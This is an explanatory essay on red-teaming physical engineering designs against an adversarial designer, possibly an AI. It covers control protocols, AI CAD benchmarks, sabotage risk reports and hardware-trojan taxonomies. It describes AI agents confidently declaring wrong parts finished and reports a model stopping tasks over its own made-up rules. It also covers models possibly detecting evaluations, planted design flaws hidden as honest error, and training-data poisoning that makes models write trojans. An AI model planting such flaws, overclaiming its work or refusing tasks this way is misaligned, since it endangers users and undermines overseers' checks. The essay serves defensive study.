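# Red-team attacks on physical engineering designs: which deliberate flaws survive testing and review

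## Engineering design, control protocols and red teams

Engineering design turns a need into instructions that a factory can use to make a product. The instructions are computer models, drawings, parts lists and calculations. People other than the designer check the design, first on paper and then on the finished product. Most of these checks are meant to catch honest mistakes. A *deliberate flaw* is a feature that someone puts into a design so that the product will fail or malfunction in service. An *adversarial designer* is a human or AI designer who wants that result while appearing to do good work.

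AI systems now model parts, write the code that describes circuits and run simulations, so engineers have a practical reason to ask how well their checks would catch flaws that an AI designer added deliberately. They can ask this without thinking that today's AI systems are hostile, because the concern is about a hostile designer that might exist.

### A bracket, from requirements to service

The design of a bracket that holds an electric motor on the side of a ventilation unit starts with requirements. Somebody writes down that the motor weighs 4 kg and turns at 3,000 revolutions a minute, that the unit will run between −20 and 60 °C, and that the bracket should last ten years. Engineers measure nearly everything later against this specification, so they can easily miss what it omits. If the unit will hang near the sea and the specification doesn't mention salt, a bracket that corrodes can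 pass every later step.

The designer then builds a CAD (computer-aided design) model, a three-dimensional digital description of the part. An engineer can use it to find overlapping parts and misaligned holes, and to compute the mass. But the model holds only the intended geometry, so every dimension is exact and the metal has no scratches.

A drawing made from the model adds the permitted variation in each dimension, the surface finish and the heat treatment. A checker can find a missing dimension by comparing the drawing with the model, but it is harder to work out why a dimension was chosen. The designer may have given an inside corner a 3 mm radius for strength or because the shop's cutter is that size, and a reader who doesn't know which cannot tell whether 1 mm would do. The parts list names the alloy, the bolts and the suppliers. A buyer can use it to confirm that every item exists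 and is approved, but not that the metal delivered is the alloy listed.

Next an analyst estimates whether the bracket is strong enough. A hand calculation shows what goes into the estimate. Suppose the motor's weight, 39 N, acts 80 mm out from the wall on a flat plate 40 mm wide (*b*) and 5 mm thick (*h*). The bending moment *M* at the wall is about 3,140 N·mm, and the peak bending stress is

*σ* = *M* / (*bh*²/6) ≈ 3,140 / 167 ≈ 19 MPa.

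If vibration adds five times the acceleration of gravity, the stress rises to about 113 MPa. A common aluminium alloy begins to deform permanently near 275 MPa, so the bracket has a safety factor of roughly 2.4. In practice the analyst would use finite element analysis, in which software divides the part into thousands of small pieces and solves for the stress in each. This accounts for the corners and bolt holes that the hand calculation ignores, but it does not correct a wrong vibration level or alloy strength, because the analyst supplies both.

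In a *design review*, people or programs other than the designer examine the drawings, models, calculations and parts lists. Experienced reviewers are good at finding omissions, wrong units and shapes that have failed before. But they work from a package the designer assembled and seldom have time to redo the analysis from scratch.

A prototype reveals problems that the design files don't show, such as a bolt that a spanner can't reach or a motor that rattles at one particular speed. Its strength is weaker evidence of how strong the production part will be, because workshops often machine a prototype from solid metal when the factory will cast the part.

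In qualification testing, engineers put representative units through formal trials before production begins. For the bracket, that probably means a vibration table and a climate chamber. Most of this is *nominal testing*, done under the loads, environments and durations that the specification names. A full service life is hard to reproduce in a test. At 3,000 revolutions a minute, a slightly unbalanced motor shakes the bracket 50 times a second, so a 200-hour test applies 36 million cycles, while ten years of use at eight hours a day would apply about 5.3 billion. Test engineers make up the difference by raising the load and estimating from the results how long the bracket would last under the real load. The estimate is valid only if the bracket breaks in the same way under both loads.

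Once production starts, inspectors measure selected dimensions and read material certificates to check that the part matches the drawing, so a bad design passes if it is made accurately. Service is the only stage that applies the real loads to every unit for its full life, and by the time the first bracket cracks, thousands of identical ones may already be on walls.

In this sequence, an adversarial designer benefits most from influence over the checks. The designer wrote the drawing that the inspectors use, probably chose or influenced the analyst's load cases, and may have helped draft the test plan. Several of the checks therefore compare one part of the designer's work with another.

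### Control protocols and red teams

A *control protocol* is a set of rules for who designs, who checks and what is tested, meant to keep the result safe even if the designer is trying to subvert it. For the bracket, the rules might require a second engineer to derive the load cases from the requirements without seeing the designer's version, or require the laboratory to pick its test units from the production line. They might also require that any change to the drawing reopens qualification.

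Engineers judge a protocol against a hostile designer because an adversary can place a flaw where the checks are weakest, whereas honest mistakes are made without regard to the checks. Nobody can yet confirm an AI system's aims from its output. A protocol that is safe only if the AI has good aims therefore gives no protection against an AI with bad aims, which is the one case the company adopted it for.

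A *red team* is a group of people or systems that play the adversary, under agreed rules, to measure a defence before a real attack. In a design exercise, the red team might slip flawed designs in among sound ones while the reviewers and testers work as usual. An organiser keeps a sealed record of every planted flaw so that none reaches a customer, then counts how many flaws the checks caught and how many sound designs the checkers rejected by mistake. The resulting catch rate covers only the flaws that this red team thought of. An unskilled red team will make a poor protocol look good, so the result depends a good deal on how well the system playing the designer can design.

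### What AI systems can design in late 2026

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA dominate the market for the software that takes a chip from specification to layout, and all three now sell AI agents that operate this software. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the agents share one basic loop, in which a language model proposes a step, an established engineering tool such as a circuit simulator checks it, and the agent decides what to do next.

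Cadence and Synopsys rate their agents' independence in numbered levels, with Level 5 the highest. Siemens uses no numbers. A Cadence director called the company's June demonstration "bounded Level 5 in one domain" and placed most of its agent technology at an advanced Level 4. In March, Synopsys claimed Level 4 for going from a specification to RTL (register-transfer level) code, which describes what a circuit does. It has since claimed Level 5 for its long-running agents. The levels follow no common standard, and Tom's Hardware treats them as marketing.

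The speed claims also need care, because each is a vendor's or customer's own figure. Cadence reports that one loop of RTL validation ran over 40 times faster, down from five weeks to less than a day, and Synopsys claims a speedup of up to 50 times over its own older process. For the longer process from specification to verified RTL, Synopsys claims only a twofold speedup, or fivefold in select cases. Fujitsu, a customer, reported a gain of 10% to 30% in writing RTL. Physical layout is slower, partly because a single tool run can take days or weeks. A Synopsys executive told the magazine that people will continue to control the crucial approval checkpoints.

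Mechanical design has better public evidence, because university groups have published benchmarks with automatic scoring. *CADWorld* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 200 tasks in FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program. The agents worked from screenshots with mouse and keyboard, and a program then checked the dimensions, constraints and construction history in the saved file. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, completed 17.5% of the tasks, while a human expert completed 87.0% in one pass. No agent completed any of the 20 tasks on machining, finite element analysis or technical drawing, which are the steps that follow the CAD model in the bracket example.

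GPT-5.4 and the runner-up, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, predate the strongest models of late 2026, so these results are already dated. The score also mixes engineering ability with skill at clicking, though trouble with clicking doesn't fully explain the low scores. When Dong and colleagues let the models write commands instead on a subset of 50 tasks, the best model still completed only 16%, mostly because the saved files had the wrong structure for an engineer to edit.

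Newer models do better, within limits. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,301 tasks across 26 engineering applications and tests seven models on 306 of them. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 44.7 out of 100. The two strongest models failed mainly by declaring flawed work complete. Only 6 of 168 attempts succeeded on tasks that required a design to pass through several prescribed programs. When agents could choose their own software and route on four of those tasks, successes rose from 0 to 13 in 28 attempts. This suggests the agents could often reach the engineering goal but failed to carry the design through the prescribed programs.

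*Parametric CAD Bench v3*, by Chen, Xia and Mao (2026) of the CAD company gNucleus AI, reports a score that appears higher. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, earned a mean reward of 61.03% on the benchmark's 100 tasks. The reward gives partial credit for similar geometry and correct dimensions, so the score does not mean that 61% of the parts were correct. Chen and colleagues also caution that their checks do not certify a part as ready to manufacture.

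All of these tests check whether a file is correct, while *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the designed object would work. Its benchmark, FunCADBench, has 46 kinds of mechanism, from a wall hook to a mechanical alarm clock. The designing agent receives a plain request and chooses the mechanism itself. A second AI agent adapts a fixed set of functional tests to the resulting design, for example by deciding which handle to turn and where to hang the load. The tests run in a physics simulation, and a program uses the recorded forces and positions to decide whether the design passed each one. A design must pass every functional test and a check for colliding parts.

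Four models each had one attempt per mechanism, with three hours of working time and tools that gave them detailed reports of failed tests. The numbers of mechanisms that passed were as follows.

| Complexity | Mechanisms | Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Grok 4.6 (xAI) | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Medium | 20 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
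| High | 15 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 46 | 32 | 22 | 19 | 14 |

Much of this success depends on the tests. When Zhang and colleagues gave Astra only the written requirements and let it choose its own checks, 1 of its 46 designs passed. With a simulator and guidance on using it, 8 passed, and with the full set of tests and reports, 22 did. Scoring may explain some of the gap, because a separate agent had to adapt the designs made from the requirements alone for simulation, and an incomplete adaptation did not count as a success. But individual cases also suggest that the tests mattered. With the simulator alone, Astra tested its alarm clock's timekeeping and striker separately and delivered a clock whose hour wheel ran into the alarm lever. A gripper designed by Fable held its workpiece on the first grasp but let it tip over on release, so the second grasp missed it. Fable widened the pads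 and the support after the formal test exposed the fault.

FunCADBench's simulation treats parts as rigid bodies, so a pass does not show whether a part such as the bracket would bend, crack or wear out. Zhang and colleagues add that manufacturing tolerances, misalignment and variation in material can decide whether real parts slide or jam. They printed and assembled several of the mechanisms, but as illustrations rather than as a measured trial. A motor bracket is simpler than most of the mechanisms that Fable got right, so current models can very likely draw one. These scores do not show how well the models can judge whether it would last in use.

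### Whether current models sabotage work

Anthropic has published a series of assessments of this risk for its own models. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) rated the risk "very low but not negligible". Its *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) also called the risk "very low" but judged it higher than for earlier models. The update also reported that, to finish difficult tasks, the model had sometimes acted against the intentions of its developers or users.

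*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, notes that the company changed its rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" again in August, raising it from "very low" to "low". Anthropic argues in its own *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without getting caught, and that severe and pervasive misalignment which its staff have missed is very unlikely. Among the limitations it lists are that the models may be better at covert action, and may recognise evaluations more often, than it believes. The assessment concerns catastrophic outcomes, so "low" cannot be converted into a rate of deliberately flawed designs.

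The August report has received little outside scrutiny. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers state that it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

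Accusations of actual sabotage followed in November 2026. They began with a post on 24 November by Pietro Schirano, an entrepreneur who also does contract work for Anthropic, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic nie que son IA Claude soit entraînée à saboter le travail*. He claimed that Claude was trying to sabotage AI research at several stages. Other users reported similar behaviour, and Anthropic denied having trained Claude to sabotage work. Its spokesman, Edwin Arbus, attributed some of the reports to excessive caution, saying that in long sessions the model sometimes follows its own made-up rules so strictly that it stops doing the task. Drew Breunig, a software founder quoted in the article, objected that isolated screenshots cannot establish an intention to sabotage.

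According to Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.2, cited in the Russian news report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), the model stopped without running an experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty test sessions on open research problems. On the evidence so far, this is a reliability fault, and the user can see that no experiment took place.

Arbus also conceded that for the first two days after Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic applied hidden restrictions to requests about developing advanced language models, including requests to design machine-learning accelerators, the chips on which such models run. These limits were company policy and are not evidence of a hostile model, but a chip designer would not have known that the help was restricted. Anthropic estimated that the restrictions affected about 0.03% of traffic, and it abandoned the practice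 on 10 June.

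## Sabotage, honest error and how to tell them apart

The accusations against Claude in November 2026 rested largely on screenshots of bad work, and bad work has many causes. Sabotaging a design means deliberately putting a flaw into it, which requires both a harmful effect and the intent to cause it. A designer who draws a weak bracket by mistake has not sabotaged it, and neither has one who wants the bracket to crack but draws a sound one.

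One way to apply the definition is to ask how the designer would have reacted to learning that the feature was harmless. A saboteur would have looked for a different flaw, while anyone else would have been relieved or indifferent.

An honest error passes this test easily, since a designer who typed 1 mm instead of 3 mm is glad to be corrected. Negligence also passes. A designer who copies the vibration level from an older bracket without looking up the new motor has skipped a step that a competent engineer would take, but gains nothing if the new bracket cracks.

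Cost-cutting fraud is harder to classify because the person knows about the defect and lies about it. Yet a supplier who ships a cheaper alloy with a certificate for the specified one still hopes every bracket lasts its full ten years. Auditors can look for this fraud where somebody saves money, but they may miss a saboteur that way, because sabotaged work can cost as much as sound work or more.

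In outside tampering, someone other than the designer alters a finished design, perhaps by editing the approved file on its way to the factory or by corrupting the simulation software the analyst uses. The intent may be the same as a saboteur's, but the remedy differs. Comparing the factory's file with the approved one exposes an edit made in transit, but not a flaw the designer planted before approval.

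An AI designer can also produce a bad part because its developers rewarded it for passing tests. Suppose they score brackets on a rig that shakes them in one direction only. After thousands of attempts, the system may settle on a shape that is stiff in that direction and weak in the others. The design meets the requirement as written, and the training neither rewarded nor penalised cracking. Volkswagen's emissions software is closer to sabotage, since its engineers intended the higher emissions on the road, even if only to sell cars.

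### Two identical drawings

Two designers could each draw the bracket with a 1 mm radius at an inside corner, or fillet, where the strength calculation requires 3 mm. One might have mistyped the number, while the other might have chosen it because a tighter corner concentrates stress and would make the bracket crack after some years of vibration. Parts made from the two drawings would have the same shape, pass or fail the same tests and break in the same place, so no measurement of the bracket could show whether the flaw was deliberate.

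The design history is a better place to look. CAD programs record the operations that built a model, and many firms keep earlier versions. If the radius was 3 mm until the strength analysis finished and 1 mm the next day, a reviewer has reason to ask why it changed. Records of rejected alternatives also help, because a designer who analysed both radii, saw the stresses and submitted the worse one knew what the choice would do. This still doesn't prove intent, since the smaller radius might have suited the shop's cutter. The designer's own notes are weak evidence because an adversarial designer can write innocent ones. Automatic software logs that the designer cannot edit are stronger evidence.

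A run of errors in the same direction across several designs is also a reason to look for a common cause, though sabotage is only one candidate. If honest errors were independent and equally likely to strengthen or weaken a part, the chance of ten in a row all weakening it would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. But honest errors can share a cause too: a wrong default in a template would make every fillet based on it too small, and copies of one AI model tend to make the same errors.

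Engineers can give an AI designer the same job a hundred times and change one detail, which they can't do with a person. They might describe a bracket as a display model in half the runs and as a production part in the rest. A small radius is probably a habit if it appears equally often in both, but much more suspicious if it appears only when the part will carry a load. The method fails if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves well during the trial, a possibility that Anthropic lists among the limits of its own risk assessment.

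For most purposes, a control protocol does not need to determine whether a flaw was deliberate. Both drawings need the same 3 mm radius, and a check that finds one error will find the other. Intent matters when the company decides what else to distrust. A typing error is a reason to recheck the other fillets, but sabotage makes everything the designer worked on suspect, including calculations and test plans that looked fine, and the company has to consider whether to keep using that designer.

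A company could avoid having to tell sabotage from honest error by treating every serious flaw as if somebody had planted it. How practical this is depends on how often honest designers, human or AI, deliver designs with serious flaws.

### How often agents declare a wrong part finished

*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) measured this rate for simple mechanical parts. Its 13 tasks included a washer, a stepped shaft, an L-shaped bracket and two edits to existing models. The agents wrote code that built each part in an open-source CAD library, and a program then measured the resulting solid against 122 checks of properties such as dimensions, hole positions and volume. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3.7-Max. The paper counts four vendors, but there are three, because Anthropic makes both Claude models.

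The central measure is the *silent failure*, in which the agent produces a valid solid and declares it done, but the part fails at least one check. Code that crashes does not count, because the crash is obvious.

Each model tried each task three times under each of three arrangements, for 156 attempts per arrangement. In the simplest, the agent wrote the code once and never saw the result. In the second, the software measured each version of the part, and the agent could declare the part done only after receiving the measurements of its final version. The measurements came without the specification's target values or any verdict from the checks, so the agent itself had to compare them with the specification. The third split the work among a planner, a coder and a checker, all played by the same model.

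| Arrangement | Declared done | Silent failures | Declarations that were correct | Attempts that passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no measurements | 98.1% | 22 (14.1%) | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| Measurements required first | 80.8% | 5 (3.2%) | 96.0% | 77.6% |
| Planner, coder and checker | 57.1% | 4 (2.6%) | 95.5% | 61.5% |

In the single-attempt arrangement, the agents stated an average confidence of 0.97, although only 64.1% of their parts passed. Across all three arrangements, the silent failures had an average stated confidence of 0.93 and a minimum of 0.60. Requiring measurements cut the typical gap between stated confidence and actual success from 0.32 to 0.09. Qwen was an exception, reporting a confidence of 1.0 whether its part was right or wrong.

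The separate checker achieved its accuracy by withholding approval, including from 11 correct parts. Overall success was no higher than with a single attempt.

Rodrigues and colleagues also tested whether the measurements made the difference. They gave agents the same feedback but let them submit new, unmeasured code and declare the part done at the same time. Silent failures rose from 5 to 14, and the share of correct declarations fell from 96.0% to 67.6%. The drop in correct declarations is far too large to be chance, but the rise in silent failures narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.056) and could be. Two of the four models also ran this version three months later than the version they were compared against.

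Most of the wrong parts were grossly wrong, with a missing recess or a hole in the wrong place, so halving every permitted tolerance changed no verdict. Nineteen of the 31 silent failures came from two tasks, the L-bracket and a plate with stepped holes. The L-bracket figures are less certain because its written specification allows two readings of the base depth, 40 mm or 48 mm. A mechanical engineer who scored a sample of parts without seeing the program's verdicts used one reading, and the program used the other. Without the L-bracket task, the silent-failure rate falls to 11.1% for single attempts and 1.4% with required measurements. The engineer co-wrote the paper, so an outside audit would carry more weight.

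The program that graded the parts also missed some flaws. After a critical review, Rodrigues and colleagues tightened its checks and regraded 519 stored attempts, which changed 18 passes to failures and no failures to passes. The original checks had missed 17 of the 48 silent failures in that larger collection.

Thirteen tasks are too few to give a rate for engineering work in general, and the models tested are no longer the strongest available. Stronger models did better even within the study, with silent failures on single attempts ranging from 21% for Haiku to 8% for Qwen. The comparison also left out models from OpenAI and Google. But the parts were simple and familiar, and a real product usually has many parts with less familiar shapes. Models are therefore likely to keep delivering some wrong work confidently for a while.

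### Why this gives a saboteur cover

*Plausible cover* is an innocent explanation good enough that people stop looking. Where wrong parts turn up every week, a reviewer who finds one more will correct it and go on to the next job. An arithmetic example shows how strong this effect can be. Let *s* be the share of finished designs that carry a planted flaw and *e* the share of the remaining designs that are wrong by honest error. If reviewers are equally likely to catch either kind, the chance that somebody planted the flaw they have just caught is

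*P* = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*e*).

Of the valid parts that agents declared done on single attempts, 18.3% were wrong. If one design in a thousand also carried a planted flaw, about one in 184 caught flaws would be sabotage. When agents had to see measurements first, 4.0% of such parts were wrong, which would raise the share to about one in 41. If honest error fell to 0.1%, it would be one in two. The share of planted flaws is invented and the error rates come from 13 small tasks, so only the direction of the change is reliable. It suggests that reducing honest error improves security as well as quality, because investigators cannot realistically treat 184 flaws as possible crimes to find one case of sabotage.

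A designer's stated confidence also doesn't help much in telling sabotage from honest error. An honest agent whose part is wrong typically claims to be more than 90% sure that it is right, so a saboteur who claims the same doesn't stand out. An ambiguous specification can hide sabotage too, since a designer can always say that they read it the other way.

An agent can report a defect in its own part and deliver it anyway without intending sabotage. In one run with required measurements, DeepSeek-V3.2 had to make a flanged bushing, a short sleeve with a collar. The bore was supposed to run the full 30 mm length but stopped at 15 mm. The agent's final reply noted that the bore was half the required length, then declared the part done with a confidence of 0.60. Carelessness is the likelier explanation, because a saboteur has no reason to point out the flaw. A person who did the same on a safety-critical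 job could still expect an investigation.

### Deliberate flaws on the public record

Three intelligence operations are among the best-known cases of someone deliberately supplying flawed designs or equipment. They show what kind of evidence eventually established intent, but they are not a fair sample of sabotage, because the public hears only about operations that somebody leaked, boasted about or took to court.

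The Farewell affair began in 1981, when French intelligence obtained about 4,000 KGB documents from Vladimir Vetrov, a Soviet colonel code-named "Farewell". The documents showed which Western technology the Soviet Union was trying to acquire by espionage. In *The Farewell Dossier*, an article for the CIA's journal, Gus Weiss recounts that he met the agency's director in January 1982 and proposed supplying altered versions of these items that would look genuine on arrival but fail later. According to Weiss, altered computer chips reached Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

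Weiss was an economic adviser on the National Security Council staff and the scheme was his own idea, so he was well informed but hardly neutral. His notes cite books and a conversation, but no internal record of the programme. The most famous claim is that the sabotage caused a huge explosion in Siberia. William Safire, who had worked with Weiss in the Nixon administration, made this claim in a column in the Taipei Times (2004). Weiss's article mentions the turbines but no explosion.

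Weiss gives no dates for the failures, so his account doesn't show how long the flaws lasted. He claims the operation "was never detected", but an American official could not easily have known whether a Soviet engineer had found a bad chip and quietly replaced it. Weiss also argued that discovery would do no harm, because the Soviets would then distrust everything else they had stolen. A company that finds one planted flaw would likewise have to recheck all of the designer's work.

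Operation Merlin was a CIA attempt to give Iran a flawed design for a nuclear weapon component. James Risen, a *New York Times* reporter, described it in his book *State of War* (2006). Internal CIA documents became public through the trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer convicted in January 2015 over leaks to Risen. The documents confirm that the agency recruited a Russian émigré engineer and date the delivery of the plans to 3 March 2000, though Risen places it in February.

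The usual explanation is that the CIA wanted to delay an Iranian weapons programme, though some people suspect that it wanted to incriminate Iran. Risen reports that the émigré, an engineer, noticed flaws in the drawings and told the Iranians. If so, the deception failed at delivery, before anybody had built or tested anything. Risen adds that the plans may have helped Iran, since somebody who knows that a design contains a flaw can compare it with other sources and use the rest. The CIA documents don't fit well with the claim that the émigré revealed the flaws. The agency kept him on until at least March 2003 and intended to pass the same plans to another country, which would be odd if it believed that he had given the flaw away, though it may not have known.

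The evidence on Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, is much stronger. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) draws on a 96-page internal CIA history and an oral history by the BND, the German foreign intelligence service. The two agencies secretly controlled the firm from 1970 and rigged its machines so that they could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA continued until 2018. More than 120 countries bought from the company. *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices* (National Security Archive, 2020) reports that South American military governments were among the customers. At times in the 1980s, Crypto machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that American codebreakers decoded.

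American and German officials did not dispute that the histories were genuine. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, also accepted the CIA history as authentic in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), but noted that some of its details about Switzerland are demonstrably wrong. It dates American use of the firm to before 1970, under an agreement with the Swedish owner. In *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020), the security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that specialists had long known about the weakened machines and only the documents were new.

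The Soviet Union and China suspected the firm of Western ties and never bought its machines. In 1977 the firm's chief executive dismissed an engineer, Peter Frutiger, after Syrian messages suddenly became unreadable to the Americans. Frutiger had visited Damascus to deal with complaints and had apparently repaired the machines there, according to The News' *The intelligence coup of the century-6*, a reprint of another part of Miller's article. Most customers had no such visit and no reason to complain, because a weak cipher machine still delivers every message correctly to the right person.

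The Swiss authorities came closest to testing whether a machine's flaws were deliberate. In 1977 a former head of research and development at Crypto told the federal police that the firm belonged to German and American intelligence and built in weaknesses on purpose. The army's signals office took until 1982 to obtain a suitable machine from a neighbouring country. Even with an insider's accusation to guide it, the office reported a year later that it could neither prove nor finally refute the allegation. Its engineers had found a mismatch between the machine's circuit and its description in the user manual. This could have come from manipulation or a careless manual, just as an undersized fillet can be deliberate or a mistake.

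Questioning people worked no better. In 1994 the police interviewed 21 people connected with the firm, including the salesman whom Iran had arrested two years earlier. Only two could report any manipulation, and the police closed the case in 1995 without identifying the owners. Swiss foreign intelligence had known who the owners were since the autumn of 1993, but it told the police that it had no sign of foreign services behind the company.

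Switzerland itself used Crypto machines. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation believes the company never sold the Swiss government a weak one, and considers it important that Swiss officials could examine the machines they bought and influence their design.

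## Classifying deliberate flaws: lessons from malicious circuits in chips

Chip-security researchers have spent about twenty years classifying ways to tamper with a circuit. Their categories give mechanical engineers a starting list of flaws to look for, though some categories apply to mechanical parts, such as brackets, much better than others.

A *hardware trojan* is a malicious change to an electronic circuit. *TrojanLoC* (2025), a paper on finding trojans in circuit code, describes the typical trojan as having a *trigger*, the condition that activates it, and a *payload*, what it then does. For example, an encryption chip might work correctly for years until one particular input (the trigger) makes it send out its data unencrypted (the payload).

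Ordinary manufacturing faults are easier to test for than trojans because engineers know how circuits break. They can list the likely faults, write a test for each and report the share they cover. But Tehranipoor and Koushanfar, in *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection*, warn that even 100% coverage of these faults doesn't guarantee that a chip is free of trojans. Engineers derive the tests from the circuit they meant to build, which doesn't contain the trojan.

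Honest design mistakes are also easier to look for than trojans. In the lecture slides *Hardware Trojan*, Tehranipoor (2021) points out that the specification limits what a checker has to confirm when looking for mistakes, whereas a trojan can add a function that no requirement mentions. Shakya, He and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits* that "Defects can be modeled but intention cannot," so they classify trojans by the opportunities open to an attacker.

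### The six axes of the Trust-Hub taxonomy

Trust-Hub is a website where researchers share test circuits containing known trojans. Its *Trojan Taxonomy* sorts trojans along six axes. Shakya and colleagues, who built the circuits, counted how many of the 88 circuits then available fell into each category. The rows don't all add up to 88 because some circuits belong to several categories and others have no entry on an axis.

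| Axis | Question | Test circuits in each category |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion phase | When did the change enter? | Specification 0, design 80, fabrication 8, testing 0, assembly and packaging 0 |
| Abstraction level | Which description of the chip contains it? | System 0, development environment 0, register transfer 51, gate 25, layout 12, physical 0 |
| Activation | When does it take effect? | Always on 11, triggered 79 |
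| Effect | What does it do? | Change function 35, degrade performance 3, leak information 24, deny service 34 |
| Location | Which part of the chip does it affect? | Processor 51, memory 0, input and output 4, power supply 2, clock grid 2 |
| Physical character | What form does the change take? | Type 86, structure 8, distribution 2, size 0 |

Researchers disagree about whether attackers can insert a trojan at the specification stage. Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby (2011), in *Hardware Trojans*, a review for the Australian defence department, report that one earlier classification treated that stage as safe, but they argue that an untrusted party could influence any stage and that a trojan might be as simple as a changed paragraph in the specification. Trust-Hub gives the example of an altered temperature requirement that makes the chip less dependable. Somebody could do the same to the bracket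 by changing its upper temperature limit from 60 to 40 °C, and every later check would then use the wrong number. The testing phase is on the list because an attacker might manipulate the tests so that they miss a trojan already in the chip.

The abstraction level identifies the description in which a reviewer could find the change. At the system level, engineers describe a chip as modules and the connections between them. The next levels down are the register-transfer level, which contains the code for each module; the gate level, which lists the individual logic elements; and the layout and physical levels, which fix the dimensions and positions of those elements. Engineers produce all of these descriptions with software called the development environment. A bracket has a similar sequence, from requirements through the CAD model and drawing to the metal part. A reviewer who sees only the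 CAD model cannot find a change to the heat treatment, because the heat treatment first appears on the drawing.

An always-on trojan takes effect as soon as the chip has power. Other trojans need a trigger. The trigger can be internal, such as elapsed time or a certain temperature, or external, such as a user's input or a signal from another component. A rare enough trigger is unlikely to occur in any test of practical length.

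*Denial of service* means stopping a function that the user is entitled to. A trojan that degrades performance leaves the function in place but makes the chip slower, hotter or less reliable. Of the four effects, this is the closest match to a bracket that cracks early. Location matters because different engineers check different parts of a chip, and a trojan can be spread over several parts.

The most useful distinction on the last axis is between functional trojans, which add or remove components, and parametric trojans, which change the dimensions or other properties of components already in the design, for example by making a wire thinner. The remaining categories cover the trojan's size, how widely its parts are spread, and whether the attacker had to rearrange the layout to fit it in.

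The counts in the table show what researchers chose to build, so they can't be used to estimate how often attackers use each kind. Confirmed cases are scarce. HiPEAC's *cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* cites a Syrian radar that failed to warn of an air strike, reportedly because of trojans, but adds that such claims are hard to confirm. The choice of test circuits has still influenced the field, since more than 300 publications had used Trust-Hub's collection by the time of Tehranipoor's lecture. A mechanical red team that copied the collection's proportions would practise mainly on triggered flaws, with very few that only degrade performance and none that start in the specification.

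### Who is untrusted

A chip company also has to decide whom it is defending against. *Hardware Trojans* (Xiao, Forte and colleagues, 2016) proposed a set of adversary models that Shakya and colleagues also use. The models involve three parties: the supplier of purchased circuit blocks, the chip designer who combines them, and the factory. Each party is either trusted or untrusted, which gives seven combinations with at least one untrusted party.

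| Model | Untrusted parties | Typical situation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Supplier | A designer buys a circuit block from another firm |
| B | Factory | A designer sends a sound design to an outside manufacturer |
| C | Chip designer | A rogue employee or a corrupted design tool |
| D | All three | A customer buys a finished chip off the shelf |
| E | Supplier and designer | An outside design house does the whole design |
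| F | Supplier and factory | A trusted designer relies on outside firms for blocks and manufacture |
| G | Designer and factory | A firm hands its own sound blocks to others to combine and make |

An adversarial AI designer does an employee's work and is also a design tool, so it fits Model C, which covers both. In 2010, Tehranipoor and Koushanfar counted commercial design software from firms such as Cadence and Synopsys as trusted, but that was before these firms sold AI agents.

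*Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues, 2026) describes one way such a tool could become untrustworthy. An outsider could plant examples in public circuit code that developers use to train models, so that a model trained on it sometimes writes trojans into otherwise valid designs. Neither the model's developer nor the chip company would have intended any harm. The defences the paper reviews include cleaning the training data and checking whether incidental wording in a request changes the resulting circuit.

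In Model C the supplier and factory are honest, but that gives little protection against a bad design. The factory machines the 1 mm radius exactly as drawn, and the supplier delivers the alloy on the parts list, even if it is the wrong one.

The three-party scheme also leaves out whoever writes and runs the tests. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar treat production testing as trusted if the customer does it in its own test centre. For the bracket, the equivalent would be a laboratory that answers to the buyer and writes its own test plan. If the AI designer drafts the plan, the company should treat testing as untrusted too. If the AI chooses the suppliers, it can bring in an unreliable one, and Model E may then fit better. A purchasing department that approves suppliers without the designer's help would keep the case closer to Model C.

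### Sabotage of 3D-printed parts

Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, builds a part in thin layers from a digital model. *Security of Additive Manufacturing* (Yampolskiy, King and colleagues, 2017) classifies sabotage of this process by *attack method*, what someone manipulates, and *attack target*, what is harmed as a result. This scheme fits the bracket much better than the trojan taxonomy does, since it covers material, shape and strength.

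The first group of methods changes the specification of the part, including the external shape, internal cavities, material and required properties. Other groups interfere with the supply of metal powder or spare parts, the printing process, or the heat treatment and machining that follow. Printing a metal part involves more than 130 settings, and some affect its strength as well as its shape, because the machine creates the material and the part at the same time. An attacker could also corrupt the equipment, which in this scheme includes the analysis software and the scanners used for inspection. Corrupted finite element software could report that a defective part is strong enough, though an analyst could catch this by repeating the calculation in a different program.

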